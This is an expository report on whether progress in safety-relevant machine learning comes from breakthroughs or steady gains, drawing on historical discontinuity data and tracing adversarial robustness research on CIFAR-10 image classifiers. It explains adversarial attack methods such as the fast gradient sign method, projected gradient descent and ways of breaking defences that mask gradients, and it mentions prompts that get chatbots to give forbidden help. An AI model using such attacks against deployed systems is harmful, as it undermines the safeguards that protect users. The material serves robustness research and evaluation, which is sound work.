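# Breakthroughs and steady accumulation in past progress on safety-relevant machine learning problems

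## What counts as a breakthrough, and how a jump in progress is measured

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Most current systems are neural networks, which consist of many simple arithmetic units. Training adjusts the connections between these units until the network produces the right outputs. AI alignment is the study of how to make such systems do what people intend, and keep doing it as they become more capable. Researchers disagree about what sort of progress the field needs. Some plans rely on existing methods improving gradually until they are good enough, while others require a new idea that nobody has had yet.

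A plan that depends on new ideas fails if such ideas rarely come, or if they come too late for the systems that needed them. How often they come and what tends to precede them are partly historical questions. According to the opening post of *What do paradigm shifts look like?*, an online exchange about alignment research, researchers should pick metrics and work to raise them if big ideas grow out of small improvements, but most of the money should go to long shots if small improvements have no bearing on when big ideas arrive.

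Machine learning has its own record of past progress, including on four research problems that matter for safety. Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to keep giving right answers when somebody deliberately alters its input to make it fail. An image classifier lacks robustness if a few invisible changes to the pixels can make it mislabel an image, and a chatbot lacks it if a cleverly worded prompt can get it to give forbidden help. Interpretability research tries to use the numbers inside a neural network to work out what the network is computing. Anyone who could read those numbers reliably could check a model for faulty reasoning or bad aims without trusting its answers.

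Reward modelling trains one model to predict which outputs people prefer, then uses its scores to train a second model. The second model may learn to earn high scores without doing what people wanted. A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that claims made at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. People who act on a model's answers need calibration to know which ones to check.

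### Three things people call a breakthrough

The word "breakthrough" covers at least three different events. A conceptual jump is a new idea or reframing that makes possible what earlier methods could not do, whether or not any score rises immediately. A discontinuity is a sudden rise in a measured quantity, and its size is the number of years the earlier trend would have taken to produce the same rise. A large practical effect is a change in what people can do or how they live. Histories of technology tend to feature cases where all three coincided, such as nuclear weapons, but often they do not coincide.

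A major theoretical advance in the physics of superconductors, materials that lose all electrical resistance below some temperature, did not produce a jump in measured progress. Grace's *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020) recounts how a 1957 theory explained the effect and won a Nobel Prize. But the record for the warmest known superconductor showed no discontinuity between 1941 and 1986, according to *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a collection of case studies by AI Impacts, Grace's research group. Physicists even took the theory to rule out superconduction above about 30 kelvin. A ceramic compound overturned that belief in 1986, but it was surprising mostly on theoretical grounds and was only 26 years ahead of the trend. A related material produced the big jump, of 140 years, a year later.

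The steamship *Great Eastern* is an example of a jump that didn't depend on a new idea. It weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship and was roughly 400 years ahead of the trend. Korzekwa (2022) observes in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* that many size records for ships and buildings fell mainly because somebody had the means and desire to build something huge with existing materials and methods. The *Great Eastern* never filled its holds. It ran at a loss for years, until its owners sold it to a company that used it to lay telegraph cable.

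Railways changed the world, though little in them was new. Miners had run carts on wooden tracks since the twelfth century; cast iron made metal tracks cheap, and the steam engine supplied the power. A contributor to *What do paradigm shifts look like?* adds that the World Bank could not legally fund research, so Japanese officials seeking a loan for their country's first bullet train persuaded the bank that the train was not a new invention.

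Penicillin was a new kind of drug and mattered enormously, yet AI Impacts found no discontinuity in American syphilis cases or deaths equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate. Deaths fell fastest slightly before penicillin was broadly used. The older drug worked nearly as well when patients took it, but penicillin was much less unpleasant to take, so more people got treated. A graph of how well the treatment works does not show that increase.

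Incremental progress means gains from tuning, scale, data and combination within an existing approach. A smooth curve is weak evidence that progress was incremental in this sense. Korzekwa notes that the long trend in computer hardware stayed remarkably smooth through major changes in the underlying technology, so some of the gains on that curve came from new ideas that did not break the trend.

### Macroinventions and microinventions

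Economic historians draw a similar distinction, introduced by Joel Mokyr in 1990, between microinventions and macroinventions. Nuvolari (2026), in *Innovation as economic history*, returns to Mokyr's original wording. A microinvention is a small step that improves, adapts or streamlines an existing technique. A macroinvention rests on a radical idea that has no clear forerunner and appears "more or less ab nihilo" (out of nothing). Later writers often used "macroinvention" for inventions with a large economic impact, which blurs two of the three meanings above. In the original sense, the railway is mostly a collection of microinventions, despite its large effects.

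Mokyr argues that microinventions are systematic and cumulative, and that they respond to prices and institutions, so paying for more of them will produce more. Macroinventions, he argues, usually come from lucky breakthroughs and respond only weakly to incentives. Nuvolari compares a macroinvention to the start of a new "technological paradigm", a shared framework that practitioners use to judge which problems are worth solving and what a solution would look like. Microinventions then fill in the details. If Mokyr is right, a funder can speed up the development of an existing idea far more dependably than the arrival of a new one.

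Steady practical improvement can lead to a theoretical breakthrough, or it can depend on one. Engineers improved Newcomen's early eighteenth-century steam engine for a hundred years before there was an adequate theory of heat, which Carnot built by studying working engines. In medicine, the theory had to come first. Physicians had a smallpox vaccine and several remedies for scurvy, some of which they later forgot, but they could not build on them until germ theory explained why anything worked. In *What do paradigm shifts look like?*, one contributor describes both cases and finds the delays worrying, since about 50 years passed between Newcomen's engine and Watt's, and about 75 between the smallpox vaccine and germ theory.

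Those intervals probably overstate the wait in a modern research field. Mokyr (2010), in *The Contribution of Economic History to the Study of Innovation*, describes innovation for most of history as a by-product of ordinary work, with an occasional flash of insight that produced inventions such as the water mill or the printing press. He argues that inventing became routine with the Industrial Revolution, as people came to understand more about why techniques worked and wasted less effort on dead ends.

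This report defines a conceptual jump less strictly than a macroinvention. A conceptual jump can have precursors, even obvious ones, as long as it makes possible something that earlier methods could not achieve.

### Measuring a jump in years

Whether an idea is radical is a matter of judgement. The size of a discontinuity is at least partly a matter of arithmetic, and AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* sets out the steps. Take the record of some metric, decide what trend it had been following, extend the trend to the date of the new result, and see how far the result overshoots. For a straight-line trend,

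$$\text{discontinuity in years} = \frac{\text{new value} - \text{expected value}}{\text{yearly rate of progress}}$$

where the expected value is the last record plus the yearly rate times the years since. A result that merely catches up after a long standstill therefore counts for nothing.

Suppose a metric was 25 in 2000 and 100 in 2010, and a new method reaches 400 in 2012. If the old trend was linear, the metric rose by 7.5 a year and would have reached 115 in 2012. The new method exceeds that by 285, which is 38 years of progress at the old rate, so the discontinuity is 38 years. If the old trend was exponential, the metric doubled every five years, so the two doublings from 100 to 400 would have taken ten years. They took two, so the discontinuity is 8 years.

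AI Impacts calls a jump worth 10 to 100 years of progress at the earlier rate "moderate" and anything over 100 years "large". The invented result is a moderate discontinuity on one reading of the earlier trend and not a discontinuity on the other. When the case is ambiguous, the group leans towards the exponential reading. It also starts a new trend if progress has clearly moved to a faster pace. A researcher then judges whether the earlier trend was clear enough for the departure from it to mean much. AI Impacts calls discontinuities that pass this test "robust".

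The choice of curve matters just as much with real data. The *Great Eastern* is about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in the size of warships, which stand in for ships in general. But warship size grew more like a hyperbola, a curve that steepens towards vertical, and the ship is only 11 or 13 years ahead of that curve. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* makes the same point with world economic output over the past 10,000 years. One hyperbola fits the whole period, so the Industrial Revolution can be counted as continuous, even though it was abrupt on a scale of millennia.

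### What AI Impacts found

The group examined 37 trends (its final tally has 38) and found ten events that clearly advanced at least one metric by more than a century of progress at the earlier rate.

| Event | Metric | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern* | Size of ships | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
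| Second transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | Length of bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | Energy per weight of explosive | about 7,000 |
| Paris Gun | Altitude | 227 |
| First intercontinental missile | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | about 500 |
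| A ceramic superconductor (1987) | Warmest superconducting temperature | 140 |

Another 53 events produced smaller jumps, or jumps from trends too irregular to say much about. Grace expects errors in the details but would be surprised if the list of ten gained or lost more than three entries.

Several of the ten discontinuities owed little to a new idea at the time. Aeroplanes had been getting faster and flying farther since 1903, but they could not affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. When that happened in 1919, more than a decade of gains in speed showed up in the record all at once, and the crossing was about four times as fast as the best liner's. Anyone following the range and speed of aircraft could have predicted the jump. A threshold like this turns incremental progress into a discontinuity, and the same can happen with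 any test that a method either passes or fails.

AI Impacts found at least one large and robust discontinuity in 32% of the trends it studied, and such jumps supplied an average of 14% of a trend's total progress. The group was looking for jumps when it chose these trends. It gathered about ninety suggestions through Facebook, Quora, a cash bounty and image searches for abrupt-looking graphs, then followed up those that seemed promising and had usable data. It treats its frequencies as a loose upper bound. Even in these hand-picked trends, an average of 86% of the progress came from something other than large, clear jumps.

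The number of discontinuities also varied with the type of metric. Features of products, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 discontinuities per trend, against 0.7 for everything else. Measures closer to the purpose of an activity jumped less than incidental features did. Grace also made a quick observation, flagged as needing checking, that 15 of the trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and that in 14 of them such a change coincided with a discontinuity. Where that pattern holds, the change in rate matters more than the jump itself. The superconductor record, for example, rose by 0.41 kelvin a year before the 1987 material and by 5.7 kelvin a year after it.

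### A prior from fifty technologies

Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose editors presumably did not have discontinuities in mind. He judged each one mainly by reading its entry, and thought that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have and 18 probably had none. Twelve of the 50 (24%) looked like they had "big" discontinuities. He guessed that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter tests, which gives about 8% of the technologies, and he rounded this to 10%.

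He also estimated that the first big discontinuity took 88 years on average, counting from 1750 or from the start of the technology if that was later. That is about 1% a year for a technology that has one. Combined with his estimate of the share of technologies that have one, this gives a given technology about a 0.1% chance per year of a large, robust discontinuity, or roughly 1% per decade. AI Impacts' average across its own trends is also about 0.1% a year.

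The agreement between the two figures is weaker evidence than it looks. AI Impacts' average includes long stretches of ancient history in which little changed, and Sempere's figure rests on his own impressions from reading, which he admits may run high because the subject interests him. His categories also vary a great deal in breadth. "Robotics" covers many more technologies than "condoms", so it has more chances to contain a jump. Some of his big cases are also doubtful as jumps in performance. Petroleum may show only that people began to use far more of it, and radar improved quickly because wartime governments paid for many efforts at once. The transistor design he had in mind was at first slower and less reliable than its rival, and the cost of computing kept falling at much the same rate when the design appeared.

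For a plan with a deadline, the most important distinction is between a discontinuity happening at some point and one happening in time. A field can have a 24% chance of a big discontinuity somewhere in its history and still have a very small chance of one in the particular decade when somebody needs it. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, which is about the arrival of AI as capable as people, also calls the base rate of large discontinuities low.

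People disagree about whether base rates from ships and telegraphs apply to AI. In a 2021 written debate among Christiano, Ngo and colleagues, Rob Bensinger argued that once you know what kind of thing you are building, facts about steam engines and telescopes should hardly count. He compared this to someone who has walked into a bookshop and doesn't worry that most shops sell no books. Rohin Shah replied that if new facts rarely have immediate impact in field after field, there is probably a common reason, even if we don't know it, and we should expect the pattern to hold until a specific detail gives us reason not to. They were arguing about how abruptly powerful AI might arrive, but the same question applies to safety research. Shah's reply seems right as a starting point. It is also a reason to look for closer comparisons than ships, and past work on machine learning problems is about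 the closest available.

### Where the method fails for research fields

The years-ahead measure has its own problems when applied to research. AI Impacts needs at least two earlier data points to score a new one, so work that opens up a problem often gets no score, however original it is, because nobody has yet agreed how to measure progress on it. Even when a metric exists, its history may be very short. AlexNet, the neural network that won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012 and set off the modern boom in the field, could be compared with only two earlier years of contest results. By that comparison, it falls short of a ten-year discontinuity. This reflects the contest's fast pace as much as AlexNet itself, since a higher yearly rate of progress means a larger jump is needed to equal ten years of it.

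Scores with a ceiling make this worse. If a classifier's accuracy on attacked images rose from 40% to 60% in four years, it gained five points a year. A method that reached 100% the following year would deliver eight years of progress in one. That is a discontinuity of seven years, so even a complete solution would not count as a moderate one. A field can also look stagnant near the ceiling because few points are left to gain. Counting halvings of the error rate partly fixes this, and AI Impacts got the same result for AlexNet when it tried a logarithmic scale. But a fall from 2% error to 1% then counts as much as a fall from 40% to 20%, which may not reflect what people care about.

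Hindsight can make progress look more or less sudden than it was. Famous advances can look too sudden because people forget what came before them. When Korzekwa looked into such advances, he was often surprised to find lesser-known progress just before them that shrank or erased the calculated jump. For example, the laser followed the argon flash and a series of electric discharge lamps. (He thinks there is about a 50% chance that at least one of the patterns he describes is mostly wrong.) Progress can also look too smooth, because a researcher who searches enough archives and tries enough metrics can fit nearly any event to a smooth curve, including events that surprised almost everyone at the time.

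A reported advance in a research field may also turn out not to be real, a problem that is rare for ships. There was likewise no doubt that shells from the Paris Gun were landing in Paris. A machine learning result, however, is a claim about how a method performs under certain tests, and the tests may be too weak. An overturned result is an announced advance that later testing shows to be absent or much smaller than reported. It can look like a clear discontinuity if it is scored on the day of the announcement.

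A real gain can also fail to last. The first transatlantic telegraph cable made the largest jump of the message records in the table, but it broke down permanently after three weeks, and it took eight years to get another one working.

For any advance in the four fields, then, the number of years ahead of trend is only part of what one needs to know. Four questions cover the rest:

- What changed? It may have been an idea, a score, what people could do in practice, or some mixture.
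- How large and how sudden was the change, on a metric that existed beforehand if there was one?
- What earlier work did it rest on, including work that the usual telling leaves out?
- Did it last, once other people had tested it, attacked it or tried to build on it?

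## Image classifiers under small perturbations

Researchers have tested image classifiers against attacks in much the same way since 2017, so their results can be compared over time. The test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck, each 32 pixels square. Networks train on 50,000 of the photographs and are tested on the other 10,000. An attacker may change every colour value in a test image by at most 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, a limit written as 8/255. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under an attack within that limit. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard for such tests, an ordinary network has an accuracy of 94.78% on unaltered images and a robust accuracy of zero.

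### How the problem came to light

A network's loss is a number that measures how wrong its output is. Training computes the gradient of the loss, meaning how much the loss would rise or fall if each connection in the network changed slightly, and then adjusts the connections to lower the loss. Someone with a copy of the network can do the same calculation for each pixel of an input image, and then change the pixels to raise the loss.

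In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network give a chosen wrong label. They found one for every image they tried, on every network they studied. AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet contest, labelled a series of photographs as ostriches after changes that averaged less than 2 on the 0–255 scale of pixel values.

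Random noise does far less damage than changes chosen to cause errors. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, a network still classified 51% of images correctly under random noise strong enough to make the digits hardly readable. Chosen changes about a sixteenth as strong reduced accuracy to zero. More surprisingly, an altered image that one network misclassified often caused errors in others too, including networks with a different design and networks trained on a separate half of the data. The weakness was therefore not specific to one training run, and an attacker with no access to a network could prepare the attack on a substitute.

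Szegedy and colleagues also tried to fix the problem by mixing altered digits into the training data. This brought the error on ordinary digits below 1.2%, compared with about 1.3% for a carefully tuned standard method. But their search for altered digits took so much computation that nobody could test this extensively.

### A cheap attack and a first defence

A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the search with a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

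$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the network's connection weights and $L$ the loss. $\nabla_x$ is the gradient with respect to the pixels, and the sign function keeps only whether the gradient is positive or negative at each pixel. The attacker computes the gradient once and moves every pixel by the full limit $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss.

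The method came out of a theory about why networks are vulnerable. If a unit multiplies each of its $n$ inputs by a weight and adds up the results, and the weights have an average size of $m$, then moving every input by $\varepsilon$ in the worst direction shifts the total by $\varepsilon m n$. With $\varepsilon = 0.03$ and $m = 0.1$, the shift is 0.03 for ten inputs but about 9 for the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image, so many changes too small to see add up to a large one. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave enough like such sums to share the weakness.

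The attack took little computation, so researchers could generate fresh altered images throughout training. On MNIST, with pixel changes of up to a quarter of the brightness range, this training cut a network's error on attacked digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size barely helped, leaving the error at 86% or 90% depending on the kind of noise, so the gain came from using changes chosen to make the network fail.

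The theory that near-linearity causes these errors has not held up so well. A typical network divides the space of possible images into regions, and within each region it behaves exactly like a weighted sum. If the theory were right, an image and its altered copy should lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they lie in different regions, and that the path between them crosses more boundaries than a path in a random direction. The technique was useful before there was a sound explanation of why it worked.

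### The min-max objective

The first defence had a more practical flaw: it protected against one attack. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started from the question of what a robust network should guarantee, and wrote it as

$$\min_{\theta}\;\; \underset{\text{images } x,\ \text{labels } y}{\text{average}}\;\Big(\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}}\; L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big)$$

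The set $\mathcal{S}$ contains every change $\delta$ the attacker may make, such as all changes of up to 8/255 per colour value, and $x + \delta$ is the attacked image. The inner $\max$ picks the allowed change that makes the loss largest, which is the best possible attack on that image. The average is over all the labelled images the data source might supply. The outer $\min$ picks the connections $\theta$ that make this worst-case average as small as possible. If the loss is tiny even for the worst allowed change, no attack within the limit can succeed, including attacks that nobody has invented yet.

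Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent, which is roughly the fast gradient method in many small steps. The attack starts at a random point within the limit, takes a small step that raises the loss, moves back inside the limit if the step went past it, and repeats. To check whether the attack was getting stuck in poor solutions when much better ones existed, they ran it from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images. The runs ended at different altered images but at nearly the same loss, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attacker who relies on gradients would do much better.

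Training then alternates between the two halves of the formula, attacking each image using the current network and then adjusting the network on the attacked images. On CIFAR-10, the resulting network classified 45.8% of images correctly under the strongest attack tested. Networks trained against the one-step attack learned to handle only that attack's narrow range of changes, and showed no robustness against the many-step version when the limit on perturbation size was large. Small networks trained against the strong attack assigned every image to the same class, although they could learn to classify unaltered images.

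Most of the ideas were old. The statistician Abraham Wald had studied objectives of this form from 1939 onwards, and robust optimisation had been a field for decades. In 2015 two groups wrote versions of the objective for neural networks, but they used one-step attacks. One group reported 70% accuracy at a perturbation limit that would have let an attacker turn every picture a uniform grey, which shows that its test was weak. Mądry and colleagues added evidence that a many-step attack solves the inner problem well enough to train on, and they used networks large enough to benefit.

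This is hardly a macroinvention by Mokyr's standard, because it had clear forerunners. It is still a conceptual jump in the looser sense, because it turned a contest between particular attacks and defences into one well-defined problem and produced a kind of network that earlier training methods could not. It came three and a half years after the weakness was discovered. The years-ahead measure cannot be applied here, because earlier methods had made no lasting progress on CIFAR-10 at this perturbation limit, so there was no yearly rate to divide by.

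Mądry and colleagues called the CIFAR-10 result "still far from satisfactory", but they expected more work in the same direction to produce robust networks for the dataset. They also released their networks and invited others to break them. The CIFAR-10 network's score has since fallen to 44.04%, less than two points below the original figure, and few defences of that period have held up as well.

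### Defences that only hid the gradient

A defence can defeat a gradient attack without making the network robust. Suppose the defence rounds every colour value to the nearest multiple of 16 before the network classifies the image. Rounding usually removes a tiny change to a pixel, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and doesn't show the attacker how to change the image. But altered images that cause errors still exist, and an attacker can find them by computing the gradient without the rounding, then checking the result with it. Researchers call this false robustness gradient masking, or obfuscated gradients.

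One early defence, defensive distillation, trains a second network to reproduce the output probabilities of a first. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of how researchers test robustness, credits Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner with showing that this defence fails against a better-designed attack. In 2017 they also bypassed ten methods for detecting altered images.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) was the broadest demonstration. In it, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. They described three ways a defence can spoil the gradient: it can include a step with no usable slope, add randomness, or make the computation so long that the gradient shrinks to nothing or becomes extremely large. They built an attack for each and got past seven of the nine.

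*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) reproduces the results for seven defences. Under attack, six kept between 0% and 9% accuracy. The seventh kept 55% on MNIST, but only because flaws in its implementation hindered the attack. Its underlying principle gave no protection. Four of the seven were proposed for use with adversarial training, but their figures measure the new component alone. Those figures are a fair test of the new ideas, though a harsh one for the complete systems.

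Each of these defences had looked like an advance to its designers and to the conference's reviewers. But the designers had chosen the attacks used to test their own defences, and a defence can score highly if the attack is weak. In 2019 Carlini and colleagues published a checklist for avoiding weak tests, which *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarises. A tester should design attacks for the particular defence, use several different kinds, and confirm that each attack has run until it stopped improving.

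Designing a new attack for every defence takes skill and time, so Croce and Hein built a standard substitute in 2020. AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings, so the designer of a defence has nothing to tune. Two are improved versions of projected gradient descent, and a third searches for the smallest change to an image that changes its predicted class. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients, so masking them does not stop it. Croce and Hein re-tested more than 50 defended networks. According to Talluri, they found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had in all but one case, often by more than 10 percentage points.

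RobustBench keeps a running record of how published defences perform on this test. Several have almost no accuracy left under attack, including two from leading conferences in 2019 and 2020 that score 0.28% and 0.26%. RobustBench also invites outsiders to submit stronger attacks, and ranks each network by the lowest accuracy anyone has found. A new defence now had to beat earlier ones on the same attacks, so a difference of two or three percentage points became worth taking seriously.

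AutoAttack can still overestimate a network's robustness. One 2021 network scored 71.28% against it, when the best reliable score was 66.56%. Attacks prepared on the network it had started from, which had no extra defensive component, were then transferred to it and lowered its score to 64.20%, below that of the starting network. Talluri also describes a newer attack that beats AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models.

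Seven years after the ICLR case, diffusion purification failed in much the same way. A diffusion model is an image generator that learns to turn noise into pictures step by step. The defence adds noise to an incoming image, which should drown out the attacker's changes, and has the generator clean it up before classification. In 2025 Kassis and colleagues found that earlier tests had computed the gradients through the generator incorrectly and had sampled too little of its randomness. After they corrected both errors, the robustness collapsed, even when the defence cleaned each image several times and took a majority vote. Talluri reports that a second group independently reached the same conclusion. A standard test had made evaluations of fixed networks more rigorous, but a defence with unusual machinery could still go years without being tested properly.

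### From 44% to 74%

With AutoAttack as the yardstick, the CIFAR-10 record can be traced with some confidence. These are the main steps on RobustBench.

| Year | Robust accuracy | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 44.0% | Min-max adversarial training |
| 2019 | 53.1% | A new loss function, TRADES |
| 2019 | 59.5% | Extra unlabelled images |
| 2020 | 65.9% | A larger network, with extra images |
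| 2021 | 66.6% | Better use of altered training images |
| 2023 | 70.7% | 50 million synthetic images from a better generator |
| 2023 | 71.1% | A revised network design |
| 2024 | 73.7% | 300 million synthetic images and better-chosen sizes |

TRADES adds a weighted penalty to the ordinary loss on the original image, based on how far an attack can shift the network's output. The network in the table has the same design as Mądry's, so the nine-point gain came from how it was trained rather than from its size (TRADES used a perturbation limit of 7.9/255, a trivial difference).

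Most of the later gains came from more training data and larger networks. In one set of networks from 2020, a large network trained on the standard images alone scored 57.1%. Adding extra images raised its score to 65.9%, a gain of almost nine points. A smaller network trained with extra images scored 62.8%, so the larger size added about three points.

Suitable real photographs are limited, but diffusion models can generate as many synthetic images as a researcher wants. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) varied the mix of real and synthetic training images while keeping the network the same. On a test somewhat weaker than AutoAttack, the network classified 57% of attacked images correctly when trained on only the original training set, and 74% when trained with nine synthetic images for every real one. This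 gain came from image generation, where diffusion models were a major new idea. Robustness researchers used them to provide better data for a training method from 2017.

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues tested the same ingredients more systematically by training 320 networks (*Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, 2023). Synthetic data, the loss function and the number of connections best predicted a network's robust accuracy. The choice of loss made a large difference in networks trained without synthetic data. Adding synthetic data reduced that difference and made network size matter more. The team also had trouble reproducing some of the top results exactly, which suggests that some reported results depend on fine details of the training setup.

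Progress was gradual by the discontinuity formula. Accuracy rose from 44% to 71% in six years, or 4.5 points a year, so a record that beats the last by 3 points represents eight months of progress. The 2024 record came the year after the previous one, so it was ahead of the trend by little or nothing. If progress is measured in halvings of the error instead, the gain represents about ten months. A "moderate" discontinuity of ten years would require a gain of 45 points, but accuracy is already less than 30 points from 100%.

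The average hides some unevenness. The record rose by more than 15 points between 2017 and the end of 2019, then by about 14 over the next five years. Progress was fastest soon after the conceptual jump, when a better loss function and more data were easy to add.

Papers from 2026 disagree about which network holds the record. In *VanillaBench*, a comparison of robust and ordinary classifiers, Bunzel (2026) names a network by Amini and colleagues that scored 75.28% against AutoAttack. Their method, MeanSparse, adds a component to an already trained network to suppress small variations in its internal values. A stronger attack, which replaces the new component with a smooth approximation when computing gradients, lowers the score to 73.10%. RobustBench therefore ranked the network second in April 2026, behind the network that Amini and colleagues had started from, which scored 73.71%.

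With two other networks, MeanSparse's gain under the standard test also became a small loss under the stronger attack. On CIFAR-10, adding MeanSparse to the network that had scored 71.07% seemed to raise its score to 72.08%, but it scored 68.94% under the stronger attack. On CIFAR-100, a harder version of the task with 100 classes, RobustBench shows an apparent 44.78% falling to 42.25%, just below the original network's 42.66%.

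Some results that are not on the April 2026 leaderboard are higher. Wu and colleagues report 74.97% under AutoAttack for a vision transformer, a network design that most robustness researchers had thought unsuitable for small datasets. They raised accuracy from 71.31% by using a larger network and five times as much training. Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, reports 76.4%, but on a quarter of the test images and with his own attack procedure, because his design also interferes with gradients. Given how similar results have fared, the safest estimate of the record is 74%, or perhaps 75%.

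### What more computing power would buy

If existing methods improve with scale, one might simply wait for larger computers. Debenedetti and colleagues fitted a curve to the best of their networks at each level of training computation:

$$\text{robust accuracy} = C \times (\text{computation})^{0.01}$$

where $C$ is a constant. An exponent of 0.01 is tiny. Ten times the computation multiplies accuracy by $10^{0.01}$, or about 1.023, so a network at 60% would reach 61.4%. Electricity use, by contrast, grew almost in proportion to computation. The curve rests on a hundredfold range of computation and cannot hold for ever, since it has no ceiling at 100%, but it makes plain scaling look like a poor bet.

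Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used a more detailed model. They described the loss on attacked images as

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

where $N$ is the number of connections in the network, $D$ the number of training images, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the data grows. The last term, $E$, is the loss that would remain with an infinite network and infinite data. They let $B$ and $E$ depend on the quality of the synthetic images, so that better image generators lower the whole curve.

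According to this model, the previous leading network was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. A network less than a third of the size, using the same amount of computation, scored 71.59%, almost a percentage point higher. A larger training run with a similar setup produced the 73.71% record. Both gains were incremental and still relied on the 2017 method.

Gains beyond that looked much harder. Even with perfect synthetic data, robust accuracy in the model levels off near 90%. Reaching about that level, which is also their estimate of human performance, would take roughly $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time. Their record network used a little over $10^{21}$ operations.

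The two studies give similar estimates despite using different formulas. Taken literally, the exponent of 0.01 implies that going from 74% to 90% takes about half a billion times as much computation, and Bartoldson and colleagues' estimate comes to nearly a billion times. Some of this agreement is luck, because the first figure is extremely sensitive to how the exponent is rounded, and an exponent of 0.015 would give less than a million. Both calculations also assume that methods stay broadly the same. A change like TRADES, which added nine points without a larger network, would shift the curve.

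Bartoldson and colleagues then asked whether the 90% limit came from the networks or from the test. They had three people classify the 2,629 attacked images that their best network got wrong. Assuming these people would have classified all the other images correctly, their average accuracy on the full test would be 90.46%. The attack had changed some images so much that the original label no longer fitted. Some were unrecognizable, while others clearly showed the wrong animal, and most of the people made the same mistake as the network.

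By their criteria, 727 of the images were invalid in this way. Without them, the network's score rises to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%. The study is small, and all three viewers belonged to the research team. The attacks also targeted the network, so the figures do not measure how well people would do against attacks designed for them. Still, the gap between 74% and 100% overstates the remaining room for improvement, because a tenth of the test may have no right answer.

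### What robustness costs and covers

Robust classifiers make more mistakes than ordinary ones on images that no attacker has altered. Bunzel measured this difference for 98 adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10. On average, they were 12.0 percentage points less accurate than the best ordinary classifier, which gets 99.5% right. The gap is partly due to robustness researchers often using older designs. Compared with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design, the average gap was 7.6 points. For more than half of the networks in the whole study, Bunzel used a similar design because there was no published figure for the exact one. Excluding those networks gives almost the same average gap on CIFAR-10, 7.9 points.

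The loss of accuracy is larger on harder tasks. Compared with similar designs, it averages 17.5 points on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 points on ImageNet, even though the perturbations allowed on ImageNet are only half as large. A photo service that few people have a reason to attack would lose more from the lower accuracy than it would gain from the robustness.

Robust networks now lose less accuracy on ordinary images, however. Mądry's network classified 87.14% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly, while the 2024 record holder classifies 93.68%. Robust accuracy has also risen, so researchers did not raise the robustness record simply by giving up more ordinary accuracy.

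The scores also cover only one kind of attack. A real attacker has no reason to stay within a limit of 8/255, and could rotate an image, shift its colours or cover part of it with a sticker. Talluri describes a 2023 study by Dai and colleagues that tested 16 defended models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. Average performance across the attacks had improved over time, but accuracy fell below random guessing when the attacker could choose the worst of them for each model.

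### Robustness by proof

Every figure so far depends on the strength of the attack that produced it. A certified defence instead comes with a proof that no change within some limit can alter the answer, so a stronger attack cannot overturn it. RobustBench includes one network from 2020 with a proven accuracy of 32.24% at the usual CIFAR-10 limit. The best attack reduces the network's accuracy to 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy lies between those two figures. But it gets only 44.73% of unaltered images right, and such proofs become much harder as networks grow.

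Randomised smoothing, which Cohen and colleagues established as a certified defence in 2019, avoids the problem of network size because it needs no analysis of the network's interior. The method can use any classifier. It makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, has the classifier label them all, and returns the most common label. A small change to the original image shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so it can change only a limited share of the labels.

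The size of the guarantee follows from the vote. If the noise has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and the winning label gets a share $p$ of the votes, with $p$ above one half, then no change shorter than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the outcome. Here length means the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, and $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the number of standard deviations above the average at which a share $p$ of a bell curve lies below. If 84% of the noisy copies get the label "cat", this number is about 1, and the guarantee extends as far as one standard deviation of the noise.

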